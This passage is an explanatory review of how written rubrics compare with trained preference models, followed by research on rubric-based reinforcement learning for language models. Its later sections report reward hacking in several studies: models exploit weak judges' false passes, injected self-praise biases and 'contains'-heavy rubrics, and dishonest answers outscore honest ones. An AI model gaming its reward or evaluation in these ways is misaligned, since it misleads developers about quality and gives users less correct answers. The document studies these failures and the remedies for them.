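Recent research on language models fits this account, though few comparisons isolate the effect of written criteria. Chen and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which checklists drawn from a user's instructions consistently outperformed scalar reward models, which give a response a single number without stating criteria. In instruction following, the user has already supplied many of the relevant cues. The comparison can also change the model along with the criteria, since a large general-purpose model may apply the checklist while a smaller specialised one produces the single number.

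Clear criteria also seem to help a judge stay consistent. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yamauchi and colleagues that clear criteria matter more for an LLM judge's reliability than asking it to reason step by step, which adds little once the criteria are clear.

Evidence from legal work is less favourable to rubrics. The attorneys in JudgmentBench ranked work better when they compared pieces than when they scored them with a rubric, though length may explain much of their preference. In the Polish examination, an LLM judge given the official criteria still overrated judgments in which one serious fault should have outweighed many small merits.

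An intermediate method keeps the criteria but learns how to combine them. In *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi et al., 2024), a language model answered nine questions about a conversation, and a small network learned to predict people's overall satisfaction from the answers. Its error was about half that of the uncalibrated baseline. This is close to what Goldberg did, with a language model supplying the cues and people's overall ratings as the target. The network therefore also learns any bias in those ratings.

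Goldberg's result may only partly apply to LLM judges. His formulas did better than people because they removed human inconsistency. Christodoulou and Wheadon find that AI judges already agree with one another more than people do, so a rubric has less random error to remove. It can still help by supplying facts the judge lacks, such as the 45-day deadline, or by pointing it to an omission that fluent writing would hide.

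## How much of what people prefer cannot be put into criteria?

A lawyer's overall mark for a contract summary can reflect qualities her rubric leaves out. Researchers can estimate how much such qualities matter by training a model on many real judgements and comparing its predictions with predictions based on written criteria. If the model predicts people's judgements better, it may have learned something the criteria don't cover.

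The largest study of this kind came out in October 2026. Spangher and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, assembled 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts from seven fields: software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They didn't ask anyone to rate anything. They used records of choices people had already made, and divided these into three types:

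- In a gatekeeper's verdict, someone accepts or rejects a piece of work, as when a software project's maintainers merge a code change.
- In expert curation, editors or judges pick the best few from a large pool.
- In community voting, many people's votes, follows or citations add up to a total.

About 16 million of the judgements are individual decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest come from totals such as upvote counts. The researchers built 42 prediction tasks from these records and could measure the gap between the criteria and the trained model on 28 of them.

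### Three ways to predict a choice

The first predictor uses only programs. For a code change, a program might count the tests that go from failing to passing. For a story, one program estimates the shape of the plot from its paragraph breaks and the density of verbs.

The second predictor adds written criteria, which an LLM judge applies to each text. For example, the judge checks whether every inference in a mathematical answer is warranted, or whether small tensions in a story keep the reader turning pages. Language models proposed many of the criteria after seeing texts that people had and hadn't chosen. The researchers also drew on 53,413 criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

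The third predictor, the full model, is a language model trained directly on the texts and the recorded choices. It can also use the scores on the written criteria, but it doesn't have to give reasons for its predictions.

The verifiability gap is the improvement from the first predictor to the second, and the articulability gap is the improvement from the second to the third. Spangher and colleagues measure both with AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen successful text higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Suppose a predictor scores two popular stories 0.9 and 0.4, and two unpopular ones 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a popular story with an unpopular one, and the popular story scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor has an AUC of 1.

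One of the tasks uses r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them. The programs reached an AUC of 0.609 at predicting which stories were popular, the programs and criteria together reached 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. To find the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture, the researchers subtract the 0.5 that guessing would give:

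articulated share = (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 = 57%

The articulability gap is the other 43%. These percentages are shares of what the researchers call shared preference, which is what the full model can predict from the text. They exclude any agreement among readers that the full model failed to learn.

### Removing false clues

The full model could also do well by relying on what Spangher and colleagues call spurious features, which predict the choice without reflecting the quality of the work. For example, if moderators' notices appeared only on removed posts, a model could predict removal from the notice alone.

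They looked for such features in several ways. First, they scrambled the words of each text. If a criterion meant to measure the argument still predicts the outcome from scrambled words, it must be measuring something else, such as length or vocabulary. They also compared texts that shared a suspected feature, to see whether a criterion still predicted success among them. Finally, they used a language model to classify each criterion by whether it concerns the quality of the work or only the circumstances in which people posted or collected it.

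To check these tests, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. The tests flagged both criteria that detected the mark, including one worded to look like a point about comic technique, and none of the 112 genuine criteria.

After identifying a spurious feature, the researchers either deleted it from the texts, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its estimated contribution from the model's score. For popular stories, subtracting the contribution of 70 spurious features lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. The published share of 57% is based on the higher AUC. With the lower one, it would be 0.165 / 0.237, or 70%.

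The researchers regard 0.737 as a lower bound because the subtraction also removes some real quality. If better stories tend to be longer, for example, removing the effect of length removes part of the effect of quality. They prefer to add the spurious features to the criteria-based model too and measure how much the full model improves on it. The improvement is 0.099, or 34% of the 0.292, so the articulated share on this comparison is about 66%.

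Deciding which features are spurious takes judgement. The list of spurious features for stories includes short, staccato paragraphs, which a reader might consider part of the style. The list for public comments on proposed regulations includes first-hand experience of local conditions, although an agency could have good reason to answer a comment from someone who lives near the site.

The choice affects the results. On 13 tasks, the researchers compared the full model's score after subtraction with the score from criteria. The full model was still ahead on only three: popular stories, highly cited papers and one task about public comments. They consider the other ten uninformative because the subtraction is so severe, but those ten aren't strong evidence of a gap until someone finds a better way to separate false clues from quality.

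### Estimating the criteria nobody found

The gap could also be too large if the search missed useful criteria. To estimate how many it missed, the researchers used capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, then fishes again. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second catch, the more fish the first catch probably missed.

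In this study, language models propose criteria in rounds, and a proposal that repeats an earlier one is like a marked fish. In the last round for popular stories, about 37% of the proposals were new. The search had raised the AUC by 0.015 by then. If the most valuable criteria tend to turn up first, the undiscovered ones should add no more than

0.015 × 0.367 / (1 − 0.367) = 0.009

This would put the limit for written criteria at 0.674, still far below the full model's 0.792. The researchers checked the method by cutting searches short, calculating the limit at that point, and comparing it with what the later rounds found. They write in a footnote that the limit held at all 30 cut-off points, but their appendix shows that it held at 18, was borderline at two, and failed at ten. Most of the failures came early in a search.

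A harder test of the estimated limit used criteria from other sources. Spangher and colleagues ran three published methods for discovering criteria on the same tasks, and one reached 0.689 on popular stories, above the estimated limit of 0.674. The estimate describes what more rounds of the same search would find, and a different search can find criteria that the first would rarely propose.

The researchers therefore pooled the criteria from all the methods, which raised the AUC to 0.703, and added the allowance of 0.009 to get 0.712. The articulated share of the preference for popular stories depends heavily on which correction one accepts:

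| Criteria | Full model | AUC from criteria | AUC of full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | As published | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| The researchers' own | Spurious features subtracted | 0.665 | 0.737 | 70% |
| Pooled, with allowance | As published | 0.712 | 0.792 | 73% |
| Pooled, with allowance | Spurious features subtracted | 0.712 | 0.737 | 89% |

The last row is an extreme case that favours the criteria, because it corrects only the full model for spurious features. A gap remains in every row, but its size varies from 11% to 43%. Across the 13 tasks with such a limit, pooling the criteria and adding the allowance cut the average gap from 38% to 21% of shared preference, and on two of those tasks almost no gap remained.

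### Better judges and better formulas

A criterion only helps if the judge can apply it. On popular stories, the researchers gave the same 45 criteria to five language models. Programs alone had an AUC of 0.612. The weakest judge raised it to 0.619, and the strongest, which the researchers used for their main results, raised it to 0.660. On two other tasks, combining the scores from seven judges added at most 0.005. Rewriting the prompts to suit each judge added at most 0.05 on any task they tried.

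All of these judges were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Stronger judges generally got more out of the criteria, so a leading commercial model might get more still. Combining several similar judges doesn't rule out that possibility, because they may all miss the same things.

The researchers also tested whether the full model was only combining the same criteria in a better way. They tried combining the scores with decision trees, neural networks and formulas in which one criterion's effect depends on another, but none improved the predictions. They then tried to reconstruct the full model's scores from the criteria, but the reconstructed scores had a correlation of only 0.56 with the originals. The part the reconstruction missed accounted for 85% of the published gap on popular stories. So the full model had learned something the criteria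 didn't contain, although this test can't show whether it was quality or a false clue.

### Which preferences have the largest gaps?

Spangher and colleagues estimate that written criteria capture at least 85% of shared preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 66% in fiction and peer review. The table gives results for individual tasks, using the researchers' own criteria and the full model before they subtracted spurious features.

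| What the models predicted | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Highly cited papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Papers accepted by a conference | not available | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Code changes that maintainers merged | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Highly voted mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
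| Popular jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Public comments that an agency answered | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Programming answers that the asker accepted | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Articles placed prominently on a news homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

The peer-review results are weaker than they look. The models read only the abstract and basic details of each paper, while reviewers read the whole paper. The recommendations of a random half of a paper's reviewers predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model, so the model was missing much of what reviewers agree on. Subtracting spurious features lowers the full model's AUC to 0.654, below that of the criteria, and the researchers don't treat the gap for acceptance as settled. For citations, the same subtraction leaves the full model at 0.773, compared with 0.766 for pooled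 criteria with the allowance, but that result rests on only 478 papers.

Code and mathematics have gaps because the tasks involve what people choose as well as what is correct. A maintainer can reject a working change that is hard to read, and a student may accept the answer that explains a proof most clearly. The largest gap in code, 28% for merged changes, is provisional because the researchers trained the model behind that figure differently from the others.

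Written criteria worked surprisingly well for humour, which the researchers had expected to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Programs capture only about 30% of shared preference there, but written criteria raise this to about 85%. One of the two strongest criteria for jokes was misdirection followed by a reveal, which is a recognisable technique. The other was how likely a joke is to spread, and a judge applying that criterion is almost predicting the votes directly. It can do this using what it learned from text about popular jokes, without anyone having explained what makes them popular. The gap for humour may therefore be small partly because the judge uses knowledge that is still unstated.

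Length probably matters too. The jokes in the study are mostly shorter than 31 words, and among tasks based on community votes, longer texts tended to have larger gaps. Gaps were also larger for whole compositions, such as stories and papers (30% on average), than for answers to a stated problem (13%). Readers can learn much of what a good answer has to do from the problem itself, but they have no such instructions for a story.

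### Experts, crowds and communities

Criteria generally captured more of the preference behind experts' selections than behind crowd votes. In academic research, they captured 64% of the shared preference for papers that a conference selected for special presentation, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Unlike someone who upvotes, an editor who picks winners may have to defend the choice, which could encourage the editor to choose for reasons that other people can state.

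Experts' selections are also hard to predict by any method, so some of these shares are ratios of very small numbers. On one expert-chosen list of the best very short stories, the researchers report no gap. But the full model did slightly worse than the criteria (0.593 against 0.605), possibly because it had only 1,568 stories to learn from.

Gaps also tended to be larger when more people made a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in a community. But they acknowledge in their appendix that the number of judges mostly reflects the type of judgement. One person accepts an answer, about four review a paper, and a crowd votes on a story. The correlation therefore adds little beyond the difference between experts and crowds, and it can't show that adding judges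 to the same task would widen the gap.

Groups can also have different standards that are each fairly easy to state. On posts that moderators had removed from four Reddit forums for longer writing, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.606 with a single set of weights, compared with 0.889 for the full model. With separate weights for each forum, the criteria reached 0.837 on the books forum and between 0.696 and 0.756 on the other three. Much of the apparent articulability gap had come from treating four sets of rules as one. Separate weights didn't help on eight other tasks.

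### What the criteria miss

For each task, two people read 50 texts that scored highly under the full model but not under the criteria, and described what the texts had in common. Many were clearly written or contained a twist, and others were novel in concept, approach or style. The readers could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further. "Contains something new" is an easy criterion to write, but a judge can't apply it without knowing what people have already written.

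The researchers tested this by giving the criteria-based model a crude memory, which supplied people's judgments of the training texts most similar to the one being judged. This closed 46% of the gap for citations, 12% for popular stories and none for jokes. For citations, the memory alone scored 0.739, compared with 0.627 for the whole set of criteria. Whether a paper gets cited depends on what else researchers in the field are publishing, which its abstract may not show. Written criteria therefore fall short partly because the judge lacks information, which a developer could supply by letting it consult other work in the field.

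### When the two models choose differently

A difference in AUC doesn't directly show how often a developer would choose the wrong text, so Spangher and colleagues also measured selection regret. They took groups of texts from which people had picked a favourite, such as the answers to one question, and had each model choose one text per group. Selection regret is how often the full model chose a text that people had picked, minus how often the criteria-based model did.

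| Choice | Selection regret | When the models disagree, how often each picks the winner (full model : criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited papers | 0.171 | 4.4 : 1 |
| Accepted papers | 0.109 | 2.1 : 1 |
| Accepted mathematics answers | 0.067 | 1.4 : 1 |
| Papers selected for special presentation | 0.065 | 1.3 : 1 |
| Popular stories | 0.061 | 1.5 : 1 |

For popular stories, a developer who used the full model would pick a successful story in about six more groups out of every hundred. Regret was positive on 13 of the 16 tasks where the researchers could measure it. Regret also rose when they removed criteria, no matter which ones.

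But a small gap doesn't guarantee low regret. In the researchers' comparison, the gap was smaller for accepted mathematics answers than for highly voted ones, yet the regret was larger (0.068 against 0.014). When several answers are nearly equal, a slight scoring error can change which comes first.

The researchers also used the same two models to rank text written by AI systems. For each prompt, they generated 18 responses, using three language models and six styles of instruction, and added responses written by people. The response that the full model ranked highest was at about the 70th percentile on the criteria. The response that best met the criteria was at only about the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking, slightly better than the 50th or so that a response picked at random would average.

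Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria gave more credit for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave more for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. On one prompt about a necromancer, for example, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had strong escalation and payoff. The full model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue and a more distinctive voice.

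Some asymmetry is expected, because the full model can use the criteria along with what it has learned that the criteria leave out. Nobody rated the generated responses, so the experiment can't show which favourites people would have liked. The full model learned from people's choices among human writing, and what it learned may not apply to AI writing. The researchers call the result an analogue of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. But they only selected among finished responses and left reinforcement learning to future work.

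### Is the gap tacit knowledge?

Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but there may be others they didn't consider. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and no one built a program by hand. An experienced fiction editor might state criteria that neither online guidance nor a language model supplied. The study's criteria would then leave out part of what they were meant to measure, a problem called construct underrepresentation, even though someone could have stated that part.

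The full model is also a limited measure of the preferences people share. It has eight billion parameters, and the researchers trained it only once per task. On two tasks, its AUC rose by about 0.03 with each doubling of the training data and showed no sign of levelling off, although written criteria could account for roughly 90% of the improvement. A larger trained model might capture more unstated preferences and widen the gap, while a stronger judge might apply the existing criteria better and narrow it.

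The study also measures preference, not correctness. On a mathematics forum, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the asker accepted, with an AUC of 0.55 at best. This doesn't show that correctness is hard to check, because the asker may have accepted the first answer that helped, or the clearest of several correct ones. A developer who wants correct proofs should still use a proof checker, even if it is a poor predictor of which proofs people like.

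Popularity can also differ from merit. The criteria that predicted a paper's citations agreed only moderately with those that predicted whether experts selected it (rank correlation 0.47). Votes on a story depend partly on when its author posted it and who happened to see it. A model trained on those votes may learn what attracts attention, which a magazine editor might not want to reward.

People can also prefer responses that aren't good for them. *The State of HUMAINE*, by Prolific, a company that supplies human data for AI research, covers more than 100,000 comparisons between AI models. It found that people rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that training on their combined preferences would still teach a model to flatter. Some preferences may therefore be better left out of the criteria. The attempt to predict preferences also got no further than 66% accuracy, where guessing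 gives 50%, so a large part of individual choice may be impossible to capture with either criteria or trained models.

No independent team appears to have replicated the Stanford study yet. The nearest related evidence is JudgmentBench, by Yang and colleagues. It reports that lawyers' comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order of quality, while their rubric scores had an average of 0.150. This fits the idea that criteria fail to capture some of what people prefer, although the lawyers' preference for longer work may explain much of the difference.

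Researchers could test this more directly by asking experienced editors to write the best criteria they can for a set of real stories and revise them after seeing where they fail. They could then compare the criteria with a model trained on the same editors' choices. If several editors each judged every story more than once, researchers could also separate the editors' shared standards from personal taste and inconsistency. The Stanford data don't allow this separation for most tasks because they contain only one combined outcome per text.

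## What happens when a model is trained against written criteria?

In most published experiments, models improve when developers train them on rubric scores. But with enough training, a model can learn to raise its score without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. This happens because judges make mistakes and rubrics leave things out.

### Gains from rubric rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on a similar number of science questions. For comparison, they trained the same model by rewarding each answer with a single score out of ten from a judge that had no rubric. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training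 and on HealthBench, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also score higher on HealthBench. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but easier to trust, because those questions have an answer key.

Another experiment, evaluated on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, helps show where the gain came from. In the table's rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one score.

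| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One mark, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| One mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric that a model had written without seeing a reference answer. Much of the 12-point gain in the last row may therefore come from the information in the reference answer, with about four points coming from the checklist format.

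Mehta and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 ComplexConstraints tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. On tasks held back from training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost matching a model about sixty times its size without this training. It also improved on two instruction-following benchmarks from other teams, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. These gains are better evidence of a general skill, since other people wrote the criteria. But the researchers ran the training only once and compared the result only with models without this training, so a different reward might have worked equally well.

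*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write stories without human ratings or a stronger model. The method relied on a model often being able to recognise the better of two stories even if it rarely writes one that good. A frozen copy of Qwen3-4B compared pairs of the model's stories on one criterion at a time, and the program added a new criterion every 100 training steps. The newest criterion always carried half the weight.

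Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the story from a model trained on gradually added criteria to the original model's 70.5% of the time. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model to the original in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric, which uses all the criteria at once. On HealthBench, adding criteria gradually improved the score by 14.6%, and the fixed rubric improved it by 8.3%. The annotators didn't read any stories from the fixed-rubric model, so the evidence that adding criteria gradually works better comes only from model judges.

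### Why a partial reward can do harm

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. This observation, now known as Goodhart's law, is more a warning than an explanation, because it doesn't specify when a measure will fail or how badly.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave an explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. If the tasks compete for her time, paying her for the measured ones leads her to put less effort into the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may stop holding class debates. The employer can then do better by paying a fixed wage, even if part of the job can be measured accurately. This works only if the worker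 does a reasonable amount of the unmeasured work without extra pay. A language model may be in a similar position before rubric training, since its earlier training has usually taught it to write fairly relevant and concise answers. Training it on a rubric that ignores those qualities can make its answers less relevant and concise.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a related result for AI systems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a designer cares about many attributes of the world but includes only some of them in the system's objective. All the attributes draw on shared resources. Under certain conditions, the system takes resources from the omitted attributes to increase the included ones, until the designer is worse off than at the start.

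Suppose, for example, that the value of a contract summary is √(c × u), where c is the effort that goes into facts the rubric lists and u is the effort that goes into everything else, such as putting the most serious risk first. The summary has a two-page limit, so total effort is fixed at 10. The reward is c.

| Listed facts (c) | Everything else (u) | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
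| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A model that starts in the top row improves at first, because it had been neglecting the listed facts. Its value peaks at 5 with an even split and then falls to 0. Its reward rises the whole time, so a developer who watched only the reward would miss the decline.

The example assumes that value depends on the product of the two kinds of effort, so a summary that gets none of one kind is worthless. If the value were c + u, moving effort from one kind to the other would not change it. The example also assumes that total effort is fixed, but training can make a model more capable overall. If total effort rose to 20, with 16 on listed facts and 4 on everything else, the value would be 8, higher than in any row of the table. An incomplete rubric can therefore produce real gains, though only experiments can show how long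 they last.

Motwani and colleagues observed a similar peak when they trained models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence or character development. Over 200 steps, the stories kept improving on the chosen criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps.

### When the judge makes mistakes

An answer can receive too much reward because the judge passes a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something important. Suppose a criterion requires a contract summary to give both the supplier's right to suspend the service and the exception for disputes. The judge makes a mistake if it passes a summary that leaves out the exception. But if the rubric has no criterion against trivial detail, a summary that buries the suspension clause in such detail can meet every criterion and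 receive too much reward even when the judge makes no mistakes.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with two different judges to separate these two failures. The weaker judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the stronger was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On the original model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

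With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The rise is more informative than the starting level because a judge that makes random errors would wrongly pass some new criteria even if the model never changed. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

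HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The model trained with the weaker judge reached its best score at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weaker judge similarly.

Across all the runs, the researchers sorted 53,447 false passes into three types:

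- In 36.0%, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had merely implied or had left out.
- In 29.4%, the answer covered a related topic but didn't make the specific point.

The weaker judge produced about seven times as many false passes as the stronger one, but the proportions of the three types of false pass were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria should therefore help with either judge, although it would not reduce the other two types.

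In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found that the quality of its answers eventually declined. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak.

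In ordinary training, a judge's errors are mixed together and nobody knows when the model starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by giving the judge a known bias. Their training program added 0.5 to the normal score whenever an answer had a particular irrelevant feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a specific layout. They recorded the normal score separately and tested each of the four biases on both instruction-following and health tasks. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

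The self-praise bonus hurt the model's performance the most. Training without any added bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 without the bias and fell to 23.7 with it. Some other biases only reduced the gain. With the bonus for certain words, for example, the HealthBench score still rose to 44.4.

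The model began exploiting the bias as early as step 68 in one run and as late as step 478 in another. On each set of tasks, it started earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, though this relationship is tentative because there were only six runs. A developer may find this kind of exploitation hard to notice, because the unwanted habit spreads while the model is also improving. The researchers chose biases that a program could add cleanly, and real judges may have subtler ones.

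### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge can't correct for a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues showed this with the medical model they had trained using the stronger judge. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when comparing them without it.

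The judges also rated both models on a seven-point scale without using the rubric.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

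This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't train another model on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each setting only once. The stronger judge did reduce the harm, since the medical model's overall quality fell more than twice as much with the weaker one.

These results make HealthBench gains harder to interpret. About three quarters of HealthBench's rubric weight is also on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and the medical model's HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training even though the panel preferred the original model's answers. The HealthBench gains in the other studies might therefore come partly from longer, fuller answers. However, physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, and some doctors may prefer fuller answers. Asking doctors to compare the two models' answers without a rubric would help settle this.

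Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested rubrics without training a model on them. They wrote 169 tasks that call for a firm conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no trials of prevention. A model-written rubric for this task gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. An answer with this figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

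Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 tried to write a high-scoring answer without regard for honesty, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it by following the rubric literally. Claude Opus 5 then checked the answer against a separate list of claims that the evidence did and didn't allow. A rubric counted as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. The best model's rubrics were exploited 8% of the time, and the worst model's 26%. On 45 especially hard tasks, even the best model's rubrics were exploited 36% of the time, but rubrics that followed the list of allowed claims never were. Better criteria were therefore possible for these tasks, at least for someone who already knew what the evidence supported.

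The attacker could read the rubric, which a model in training normally can't. But the model gets thousands of scored attempts, so it may find the same weakness by trial and error. *ImpossibleRubrics* tests whether a weakness exists, but only a training run can show whether a model would find it.

### How reliable is the "true" score?

In nearly all of these experiments, another language model provides the score used to measure true quality. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models, Yang, Guo and colleagues used Claude, and even the "clean" score in the experiment by Wang and colleagues came from a medium-sized open model. If the training judge and the reference judge overlook the same flaw, the experiment won't detect hacking that exploits it. The reference judge may also be biased, for example against long answers, which would exaggerate the decline.

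Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the dishonest answers and the scores fixed, and changed only the setup that checked for unsupported claims. They counted 33.3% of the rubrics as exploited with one checker, 66.7% with another and 75.6% with a third. Such figures are more useful for comparing rubrics under the same checker than for estimating how often rubrics fail.

The rise and fall over time is stronger evidence than any single percentage. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that a judge that always scored ten points too low would lower the whole curve, but couldn't make it turn downwards while the other judge's curve kept rising. They acknowledge that this argument fails if the judge's errors change as the answers change. A judge biased against bulleted lists, for example, would become harsher as the model used more of them.

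Human judgments also provide some evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another. That supports the panel's verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion, but not its overall preferences without a rubric. Motwani and colleagues' annotators gave overall verdicts when comparing stories, and found that training had helped.

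### Remedies for judge errors

The most direct way to reduce a judge's mistakes is to use a better judge, but training requires so many verdicts that cost matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about twenty times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang, Guo and colleagues could afford it only for occasional checks.

A program can do some of the judge's work. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model copies that value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't fill it in when the answer lacks it. A judge scores the remaining criteria without seeing the image, so it can't give credit for something visible there but missing from the answer.

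In three training runs on different data, models trained with this method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for the final answer. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of extra criteria from the benefit of checking them by program, but the researchers also report that their precautions reduced false passes. Their scoring rule also addresses a weakness of weighted averages by giving no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion, however well it does on the rest. If "invents no rights or duties" were essential, the contract summary with the invented right to cancel would score 0 instead of 0.68.

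Rubric Dropout makes the judge's mistakes a less reliable source of reward, without correcting them. At each training step, it ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, the same ones for every answer to a given question. A trick that satisfies one criterion then works only some of the time. On science questions, Yang, Guo and colleagues found that Claude's average score late in training was 57.4% with half the criteria dropped and 50.4% with none. On medical questions, the improvement was only two points.

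Dropout, which removes criteria at random, slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The science model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, so stopping its training there would have worked much better than continuing with dropout. Motwani and colleagues also tried dropout in creative writing, where the trained model's win rate against the original model rose on one benchmark and fell on another.

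Knowing when to stop training requires a signal other than the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, the two sets of probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The measure depends on the rubric, so it may not help when the rubric is at fault.

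### Remedies for missing criteria

Random dropping and checking by program can't add a criterion that nobody has written. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, meant to find missing and vague criteria before training begins. One AI agent writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms that the defect matters. Another agent then revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks. The cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks because the rubric only requires it to name Paris as the capital of France. The revised rubric also requires the correct location.

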